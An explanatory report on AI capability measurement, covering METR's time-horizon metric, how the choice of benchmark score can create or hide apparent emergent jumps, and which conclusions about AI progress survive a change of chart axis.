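The leading AI models passed the flat stretch long ago, so it matters more for the history of the trend than for comparisons between current models. But the suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and the relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond that. A straight line fitted to longer tasks would not show the change. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

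### Minutes or equal steps

The second version of the formula also gives each AI model an ability that nobody has converted into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to match METR's published horizons on a logarithmic chart, and the two sets of points almost coincided (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which do use the curve to convert ability into minutes, were further from METR's. The difference lies in a single step:

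$$\log_2 h=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\ \text{(straight line)},\qquad \log_2 h=f^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\ \text{(curve)}$$

They think the straight line still recovers ability well because it uses an AI model's results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only some of them.

METR's chart is labelled in minutes but comes close to being a chart of ability, because equal steps up its logarithmic axis are nearly equal gains in log-odds of success on METR's tasks. The published doublings therefore represent more similar gains in ability than true doublings of human time would. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a chart cannot show both accurate minutes and equal steps in ability, so a published horizon of, say, 8 minutes may not be the task length at which the AI model actually succeeds half the time.

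An R² of 0.996 over a very wide range of horizons still leaves room for error in individual horizons. If the horizons had a standard deviation of four doublings, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%. An error of that size could matter when comparing two AI models released a few months apart, though it hardly matters for a trend over several years.

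The equal steps also depend on the logistic link function, as Lord's objection implies. Without that link, it is meaningless to claim that one step is exactly ten times another, as in the imaginary case above. The flat stretch depends less on the link, because equally difficult tasks remain equally difficult under any order-preserving transformation. Someone could choose a transformation that magnifies the small rise in difficulty between 3 and 30 minutes, but would then have to treat a gain of about five percentage points as a large one.

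### The horizon as an exponential of the score

A much simpler calculation gives almost the same horizons. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis plots the logarithm of the 50% horizon against the share of METR's tasks that each AI model completes, and finds nearly a straight line. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points. In other words, the horizon is roughly an exponential of the total score:

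$$h\approx c\times 2^{\,\text{score}/6}$$

The 6 points are about what one would expect. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, so a model that doubled its horizon would complete about 6% more of the suite.

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reproduced the exponential trend using only each AI model's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and one fixed slope, without any information about which tasks a model had solved. Similarly, in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, 2025), horizons estimated from total scores were within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

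The post goes too far in suggesting that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves, including a deliberately silly one, also produce an exponential trend. On this account, the trend appears because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and AI models' total scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The steady rise in scores is a fact about AI progress that could have been otherwise. If the same gains in score had taken twice as long, the doubling time would have been twice as long.

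The spacing of the tasks doesn't create the exponential growth in horizons either. Suppose AI models complete every task up to their horizon and none beyond it. One suite has ten tasks, which take 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes. Another has 512 tasks, which take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 512 minutes.

| Horizon | Score on the 10 tasks | Score on the 512 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 40% | 1.6% |
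| 16 minutes | 50% | 3.1% |
| 256 minutes | 90% | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 100% | 100% |

The horizons are the same on both suites, but the spacing makes the score rise steadily with each doubling on one suite and faster and faster on the other. Neither suite can show whether capability rises in proportion to the horizon, to its logarithm or to something else.

Lewis argues that treating capability as proportional to the time horizon has absurd consequences. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute step between them would be a greater advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The same is true using the 320 minutes that METR published for Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also be about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

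He admits that the Opus example may be a "cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its confidence interval is very wide, and on the 80% horizon its advance was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that grows exponentially produces such comparisons, because each doubling adds an amount equal to the previous total. Adding a constant to the horizon or changing its unit would not change this, since the gaps would keep their proportions.

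The alternative is to measure capability by the logarithm of the horizon, so that each doubling is an equal gain. Lewis bases a case for this on research showing that human test-takers' completion times tend to vary by multiples. He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A less able person would then take longer than a more able one by the same multiple on every task. METR found, for example, that its own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If Lewis is right, the exponential growth in horizons may reflect how human completion times rise with difficulty as much as how AI is improving, and AI ability may be rising linearly.

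A METR researcher who commented on *How to game the METR plot* also thinks that the time a human needs for a task grows exponentially with the task's complexity, because a complex task breaks down into several simpler ones, which break down in turn. He says an AI agent with double the time horizon may not feel twice as good, because its user has to intervene half as often but each intervention takes longer, as there is more code to understand. He would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made long tasks only about 1.2 times faster.

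Lewis concedes that time, rather than its logarithm, may be the true measure and that our impressions may be logarithmic, as they roughly are for brightness and loudness. Even on a logarithmic axis, he finds a kink at a score of about 25%, where METR's short single-action tasks give way to longer software jobs. He thinks the longer jobs separate AI models more sharply. If a job requires 50 correct actions in a row, an AI model that gets each one right 98% of the time will finish 36% of such jobs, and one that gets each right 99% of the time will finish 61%. On single-action tasks, the same improvement would raise the score only from 98% to 99%. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up as AI models moved from the short tasks to the longer jobs.

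Uneven groups of tasks can also distort individual horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range the leading AI models crossed in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours. It failed all the tasks of two to four hours, but there were only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

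### Horizons outside software

Outside METR's suite, the link between human time and difficulty ranges from strong to almost absent. Kwa and Cheng estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in other fields, and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. They found exponential or faster growth in every field where they thought a horizon was meaningful, but the rates differed widely. In mid-2025, horizons were doubling about every three months on a mathematics contest and about every 20 months for self-driving.

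METR set a minimum standard for a meaningful horizon, which is that doubling a task's length should multiply the odds of failure by at least 1.28. The average for its own suite is about 1.8. Questions about videos did not meet the standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this would be a poor measure of its ability, because a question about a long video may require no more reasoning than one about a short video. On a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed seemed to predict the results of the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well on questions that took humans a long time as on those they answered quickly.

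In ordinary office work, too, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had 41 language models attempt 12,078 examples of text-based work from an American government list of occupational tasks. People with relevant job experience estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning usable without edits. When human time increased tenfold, the log-odds of reaching this standard fell by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in their analysis of METR's data. A fall of 0.27 lowers a success rate of 60% by under 7 percentage points. In about half the job families, including legal work, the slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

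A shallow slope produces a short doubling time. The doubling time is the log-odds lost when a task gets twice as long, divided by the log-odds gained each month:

$$\text{doubling time}=\frac{\text{slope}\times\log_{10}2}{\text{monthly gain}}$$

Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, a gain of roughly 0.03 log-odds a month. With their slope of 0.27, the time horizon doubles every 2.7 months, but with a slope of 1.08, the same monthly gain would double it only about every 11 months. If the slope were nearly flat, horizons could double very quickly while models got hardly any more work done. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

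The slope that Mertens and colleagues found may be too shallow. The people who rated the answers also estimated how long the tasks take humans, and errors in those estimates flatten the curve, though Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. Every task also had to fit into a self-contained prompt, which leaves out much of what makes long jobs hard, such as working with many files or consulting coworkers. Even so, a doubling on their tasks clearly does not represent the same improvement as a doubling on METR's.

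### What human time is good for

None of this makes the horizon a bad measure of what it was designed to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Few people know what another 6% on METR's suite would let an AI model do, but most can picture a two-hour programming job. People also pay for work by the hour. An index such as the ECI can combine many more benchmarks, but nobody can tell from a task how many ECI points it requires.

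The time horizon can be useful in practice even if its doublings aren't equal gains in ability, but they are seldom equal in value either. Suppose a company has 400 half-hour tasks and 50 eight-hour tasks, and AI takes over every task no longer than its horizon. A doubling from 15 to 30 minutes saves 200 hours, a doubling from one hour to two saves nothing, and a doubling from four hours to eight saves 400. The value of each doubling depends on the company's mix of tasks, which the company can measure without a theory of capability.

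The company would also need a horizon for its own kind of task. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with horizons for real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from METR's trend using the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio between projected and internal horizons were constant, both would have the same doubling time, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October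 2026. The projections are not METR's own measurements, and the growth comparison covers only four months.

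## Can the choice of score create or hide a sudden jump in capability?

The choice of score can do both. If a long answer earns credit only when every part is right, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. An average over many skills can rise smoothly even if each skill appears abruptly.

Researchers have argued about whether the choice of score can create a sudden jump since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability **emergent** if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. To find examples, they plotted published test results against the computation used to train each model. In one test, models added and subtracted three-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores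 rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, a size that took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in a similar way at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models' answers had been improving smoothly, and that researchers had created the jumps by choosing scores that distort this improvement.

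### Twenty tokens in a row

A language model writes its answer one **token** (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the right answer has 20 tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. Here are five imaginary models, each better than the one before.

| Chance per token | Exact match | Half marks for each correct half | Wrong tokens | Log-probability of the right answer |
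|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 8 | −10.2 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 11% | 4 | −4.5 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 35% | 2 | −2.1 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 60% | 1 | −1.0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 90% | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Progress seems to speed up on exact match, which counts only perfect answers and rises by 1, 11, 24 and 46 percentage points, but seems to slow down on the number of wrong tokens, which falls by 4, 2, 1 and 0.8. The models rank in the same order on every score. The last column is the natural logarithm of the exact-match column, but its largest gain is between the first two models, where exact match rises by only 1 point.

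Longer answers make the effect stronger. A model with p = 0.90 gets 59% of five-token answers right, but only 0.003% of 100-token answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, which can weaken the effect. If a model got either every token right or every token wrong in each answer, exact match would equal p.

The researchers tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Measured by exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

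They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scores, exact match or the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores.

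Their most direct demonstration was to create new jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form. If Z is a continuous score for a model of size s, and τ is the pass mark, the benchmark reports

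$$A_s=P(Z_s>\tau)$$

If Z rises slowly with size and barely varies between questions, A can go from 0 to 1 almost at once.

### When 1% looks like zero

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. The first model in the table gets about one question in 27,000 right, and the second gets about 1.2% right. On a test with 100 questions, the second model has a 31% chance of getting none right. Both models could therefore appear on a chart as 0%, although the second makes half as many token errors.

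A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed had only 32 questions. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, even when scored by exact match. The smaller models had been able to do a little arithmetic, but the earlier tests were too short to detect it.

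### When only a perfect answer will do

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. In an appendix, they measured the loss of LaMDA models on six BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved among the smaller models even though the usual scores stayed near chance. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss started to improve faster at the size where the usual score jumped. The jumps also remained when they used scores that give partial credit.

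Partial credit doesn't settle whether a jump comes from the choice of score, because it can have the same problem in a milder form. In the table, the score that gives half marks for each correct half still stays near zero for the first model, since all ten tokens in a half have to be right. BLEU, one of the partial-credit scores that Wei and colleagues used, rewards matching runs of up to four words. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. The faster improvement in the loss is harder to attribute to the choice of score, because the loss has no threshold that an answer must reach to get credit.

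For some tasks, though, nobody wants partial credit. Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible score for unscrambling a word. A 20-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless to a bank. If each digit is a token, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of usable account numbers from 12% to 82%. The sudden rise in usefulness is real, even if the model's skill at copying digits improved gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best score may depend on what people want.

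The bank still has a reason to track wrong digits. If it sees p rise from 0.60 to 0.80 to 0.90, it can calculate p²⁰ and expect a steep rise in usable numbers soon. Someone who tracks only exact match sees 0%, 1% and 12%, and may not expect that rise.

### Jumps that remain on continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test results against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. At any given loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores. On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.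 MMLU had over 14,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so too few questions can't explain why its scores stayed flat.

Du and colleagues also tried continuous scores on the two exams. The probability that the models gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared errors over all four options (lower is better), improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not progress. A model that is always certain of option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so only a score below 0.75 shows any ability.

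Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used Brier scores to argue that LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks were artefacts of the scoring. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tasks, which would mean the jumps remained. They had to guess how the earlier paper normalised its scores, but they are right that a smooth curve below chance is not evidence that an ability is improving gradually.

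Schaeffer later found that continuous scores can be hard to predict too. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores and the computation used to train them. When the score was the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions on ARC Challenge, a science test.

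Turning log-probabilities into probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged, because it preserves order. Many multiple-choice scores also require dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, and this step reduced the share of questions with a high correlation to about 40%. Using the Brier score didn't restore that share, and using accuracy reduced it further.

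The reason is that these scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The probability of the right option is the same in both cases, so no rescaling of that number can predict whether the model answers correctly.

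### The luck of the training run

Most charts of ability against size show one model of each size. But training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, and a number called the **seed** determines them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size, with different seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

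A simplified example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 10%.

| | Smallest | Small | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% |
| Most common score | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 10% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size might see a jump at any point, or even a fall. The chart would show a sharp threshold in size, even though the odds of a high score change only gradually.

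Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match caused the two groups by using a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained. They also tested larger models by resetting part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs finished near 0% on the exam and others at 25% or more. The runs near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while many of the others were still close to guessing. A model with three times as many parameters learned the format every time. This suggests that some jumps on multiple-choice exams come from learning the answer format rather than the subjects being tested.

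Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. All the models in the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smallest never did.

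The jump coincided with a change in the models' **attention patterns**, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of what the later one could. This is better evidence than the shape of a curve because it identifies a change inside the model. However, they mostly tested single prompts, and the saved versions were usually 1,000 training steps apart, so some of the jumps may have been fast but gradual rises.

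Even with a good score, a model's answers can also improve suddenly while its internal features develop gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually built up useful internal features on algorithmic tasks before they suddenly mastered the whole task.

The choice of score therefore explains many of the original jumps, but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes from the research that carefully chosen scores can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. Jumps are only one kind of irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the others showed sudden breakthroughs, some showed larger models doing worse, and some showed no trend. The best evidence on the role of luck comes from small models, because training a leading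 model hundreds of times would cost too much.

### How a smooth score can hide a jump

A score near its ceiling can hide a large improvement, as in the earlier example of jobs that require 50 correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete in a row half the time is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point, but the number of steps it can complete in a row with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument to warn that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of the tasks that models can finish grows quickly. The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, but in the paper's experiments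 accuracy was not constant over long tasks.

Averaging can hide jumps even when no score is near its ceiling. If a test has one question on each of 100 skills, and each skill appears suddenly but at a different model size, the total score rises one point at a time and its chart looks smooth.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that something like this explains why pretraining loss falls so smoothly. They suggest that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the first 10 skills lacks the right skill 5.8% of the time. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in skills cuts failures by about a factor of ten, so the failure rate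 follows a smooth power law even though the model learns every skill abruptly. The paper reports some support for this in language models but calls the finding tentative.

Researchers can look for hidden jumps by splitting an average score into separate scores for groups of examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and others, who split a language model's loss this way and found breakthroughs on particular groups that were not visible in the overall loss.

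Averaging can also create a jump. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and found that results on easy and hard questions at first moved in opposite directions as models grew. Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones, and from one model to the next the score on the easy half rises from 30% to 40% while the score on the hard half falls from 30% to 20%. The total stays at 30% even though both halves have changed. If the next model gets 70% on the easy half and 40% on the hard half, the total jumps to 55%.

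### What a change of scale cannot remove

Suppose a score jumps from 10 to 40 at an exact model size, without passing through the values between. Squaring the scores turns this into a jump from 100 to 1,600, and taking base-10 logarithms turns it into a jump from 1 to about 1.6. Every continuous, strictly increasing rescaling leaves a gap at the same model size, because it keeps different scores different. Such a rescaling also can't put a gap into a curve that had none.

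The steepness of a continuous rise depends on the choice of score. When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, exact match on 20 tokens rises by 70 points, while the share of correct tokens rises by 9. On an ordinal scale, it is therefore meaningless to say that an ability appeared "sharply" without naming the score. A pass mark is a different kind of change because it treats all scores on the same side of the mark as equal. It can create a gap in a smooth curve, and it can hide a real gap that lies entirely above or below the mark.

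A flat stretch also stays flat when the scores are spaced differently, because equal scores stay equal. Du and colleagues found that models stay at chance until their loss falls to about 2.2. That finding doesn't depend on how the test scores are spaced, but the rate of improvement after that point does.

The division of runs into groups of successes and failures is less secure. If no run scores between 20% and 70%, a gap will remain under any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling. But two peaks with some runs in between can come from the scale alone. Suppose the log-odds of success across runs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. Converting them to percentages turns the one peak into two, with 23% of runs scoring below 10%, another 23% above 90%, and only 5% between 45% and 55%. It therefore matters that Zhao and colleagues also found two groups when they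 used the loss.

Nobody can observe a true discontinuity in scores as model size increases, because there are always intermediate sizes that nobody has trained. If one model scores 10% and the next size up scores 80%, a model between them might have scored 45%. We would learn more about how abrupt the jump is by training that model than by rescaling the other two scores in any way.

For safety testing, a steep rise can be as serious as a true jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that if a capability can appear after a small increase in size or training, tests of intermediate versions give limited assurance about the final model. A developer who tests for a dangerous ability during training needs to know how far the success rate could rise between two tests. If only complete successes are dangerous, exact match is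 the right score for that risk, and token error can give an earlier warning.

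## Which conclusions about AI trends survive a change of axis?

Conclusions about which model is ahead, and about when a developer first reached a given level, survive any change of axis that keeps the models in order, but conclusions about whether progress is speeding up usually don't. Lewis opens *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* with two charts that seem to conflict on this point. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models follow a nearly straight line. On METR's time horizon, they follow a curve that gets steeper. Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis. If every 5 ECI points double the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index, a straight line that rises 15 points a year on the ECI becomes a curve on the time horizon chart, going from 1 hour to 8, 64 and then 512 hours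 over three years.

A single series of percentages can look even more varied. Suppose the odds that the best model solves a benchmark's tasks triple every year.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Growth factor | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | | | |
| 2 | 10% | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 25% | 15 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 2.0 | 1.10 |

Suppose successive models score 10%, 25% and 50% on a benchmark. Progress speeds up on a linear axis, because the gains are 15 and then 25 percentage points. It slows down on a logarithmic axis, because the score grows by a factor of 2.5 and then 2. It is steady on a log-odds axis, because the odds of a correct answer triple each time. If the odds keep tripling, the next two scores will be 75% and 90%, and progress will slow on the linear axis too, with gains of 25 and then 15 points.

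### Up and down, but never sideways

Changing the vertical axis of a chart moves its points up or down but not sideways, so the dates and the time between them stay the same. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to pass it was GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025, and the first Chinese model to pass it was Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, six months later. Because time lags are measured on a ratio scale, we can meaningfully say that the second lag was a quarter shorter than the first.

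In ECI points, however, the gap seems to have widened. The best Chinese model in the table was 5.2 points behind GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out, and 7.0 points behind Gemini 3 Pro when that came out. Unlike the comparison between the lags, the comparison between these two gaps depends on the spacing of the scale.

Lags are still subject to measurement error. GLM-5.1 scored 150.9, with a 90% interval starting at 149.3, so a Chinese developer may have caught up with GPT-5 a little later than estimated. A different mix of benchmarks could also reorder the models, which would change the lags.

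By the same reasoning, we can compare two developers' speeds without an interval scale by timing them over the same stretch. OpenAI took 12 months to go from about 147 points (o3) to about 162 (GPT-5.5 Pro). Anthropic took a little over 8 months to go from 147 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 162 (Claude Fable 5). Anthropic was about 1.5 times as fast over this stretch on any scale that keeps the models in order, though it started later and may have had an easier path. This method can't compare Anthropic with its own past, because each developer covers a stretch only once.

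The claim that AI has "hit a wall" survives a change of axis if it means that no new model has beaten the old ones, but it requires an interval scale if it means that models are improving more slowly.

### Exponential growth and its doubling time

Suppose that a quantity h doubles every T months, and that someone prefers to measure capability by a power of it, such as its square or square root. Then

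$$h=h_0\,2^{t/T}\quad\Rightarrow\quad h^b=h_0^b\,2^{bt/T}$$

The new quantity also grows exponentially, but its doubling time is T/b. If the time horizon doubles every four months, its square root doubles every eight. A power transformation therefore preserves the conclusion that AI capability is growing exponentially, but changes the doubling time. It also preserves the ratio between two doubling times. If the horizon's doubling time halves from eight months to four, the square root's also halves, from 16 months to eight.

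Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line. Adding a constant also stops the growth from being exponential, but it preserves the ratios between successive gains. Adding 10 to each term of the series 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which no longer doubles, though each gain is still twice the one before. On an interval scale, it is therefore meaningful to say that yearly gains are doubling, but not that capability itself is doubling.

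### What happens at a sharp bend

One kind of speed-up survives almost any change of axis. Suppose that a score y rises with slope m₁ just before some date and slope m₂ just after it, without a jump, and that the bend occurs at the level y₀. Now replace y with g(y), where g is smooth and increasing and has a slope g′(y₀) that is not zero. By the chain rule, both slopes get multiplied by g′(y₀), so

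$$\frac{\text{new slope after}}{\text{new slope before}}=\frac{g'(y_0)\,m_2}{g'(y_0)\,m_1}=\frac{m_2}{m_1}$$

The ratio stays the same because both slopes belong to the same level, where the rescaling stretches them equally.

In practice, slopes are estimated from models released weeks or months apart, and the longer the period, the more a change of scale can change the ratio of the slopes before and after a bend. For example, a line might rise by 6 points a year before a bend and 14 points a year after it, which is 2.3 times as fast. One could rescale it so that the value doubles every 5 points, as with the time horizon, or so that the value of a further point halves every 5 points. The table compares the gain after the bend with the gain before it.

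| Time on each side of the bend | Original scale | Doubling scale, 2^(y/5) | Flattening scale, 1 − 2^(−y/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| One month | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| One year | 2.3 | 10.6 | 0.7 |

All three scales show nearly the same speed-up over a week, but over a year the result ranges from a more than tenfold speed-up to an apparent slowdown. A speed-up measured over a short period is therefore firmer evidence than a comparison between distant periods, in which the models are at very different levels.

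Short periods are too noisy to be useful. Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 150.0, with a 90% interval from 148.0 to 152.7, which implies a standard error of about 1.4 points. If two models have independent errors of that size, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points. For models released a month apart, this gives the slope an error of about 24 points a year, which is too large to detect a change from 6 to 14 points a year. For models released a year apart, the error is only about 2 points a year, but over that period the choice of scale matters a great deal. The same problem affects a bend that takes a year to develop, because the slopes before and after it are measured at different levels.

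The result also fails if the scale itself has a kink, for instance where a test's tasks change from short to long. Such a kink occurs at a particular level on the scale, so every developer's line should bend when it reaches that level, whatever the date.

| Claim | Changes of the vertical axis that it survives |
|---|---|
| A passed B in May, and B caught up eight months later | Any that keep the order |
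| The slope doubled at a sharp bend | Any smooth, increasing change with a nonzero slope there |
| Progress was steady; this year's gain was twice last year's | ax + b |
| Growth is exponential; the doubling time has halved | ax^b |
| The doubling time is four months | ax |

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of successive models, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the following six months.

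Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of models, predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier kinds. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no speed-up.

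Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon because progress then follows a roughly straight line. On an axis in minutes, even a steady doubling would have counted as a speed-up. The jump also affects the comparison, because it puts the two slopes at different levels of the scale. If reasoning models started 5 points higher on the ECI, a slope ratio of 2.3 would become 4.7 on the doubling scale above and 1.2 on the flattening one.

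Lewis suspects that the three speed-ups have a common cause in the tests used to measure them. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards emphasise mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Only one benchmark in the mathematics index is older, and it separates models less sharply than the others. The bend in that index also looks smaller to him than the one in the ECI, though he admits this may be wishful thinking. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests could not have shifted in this way.

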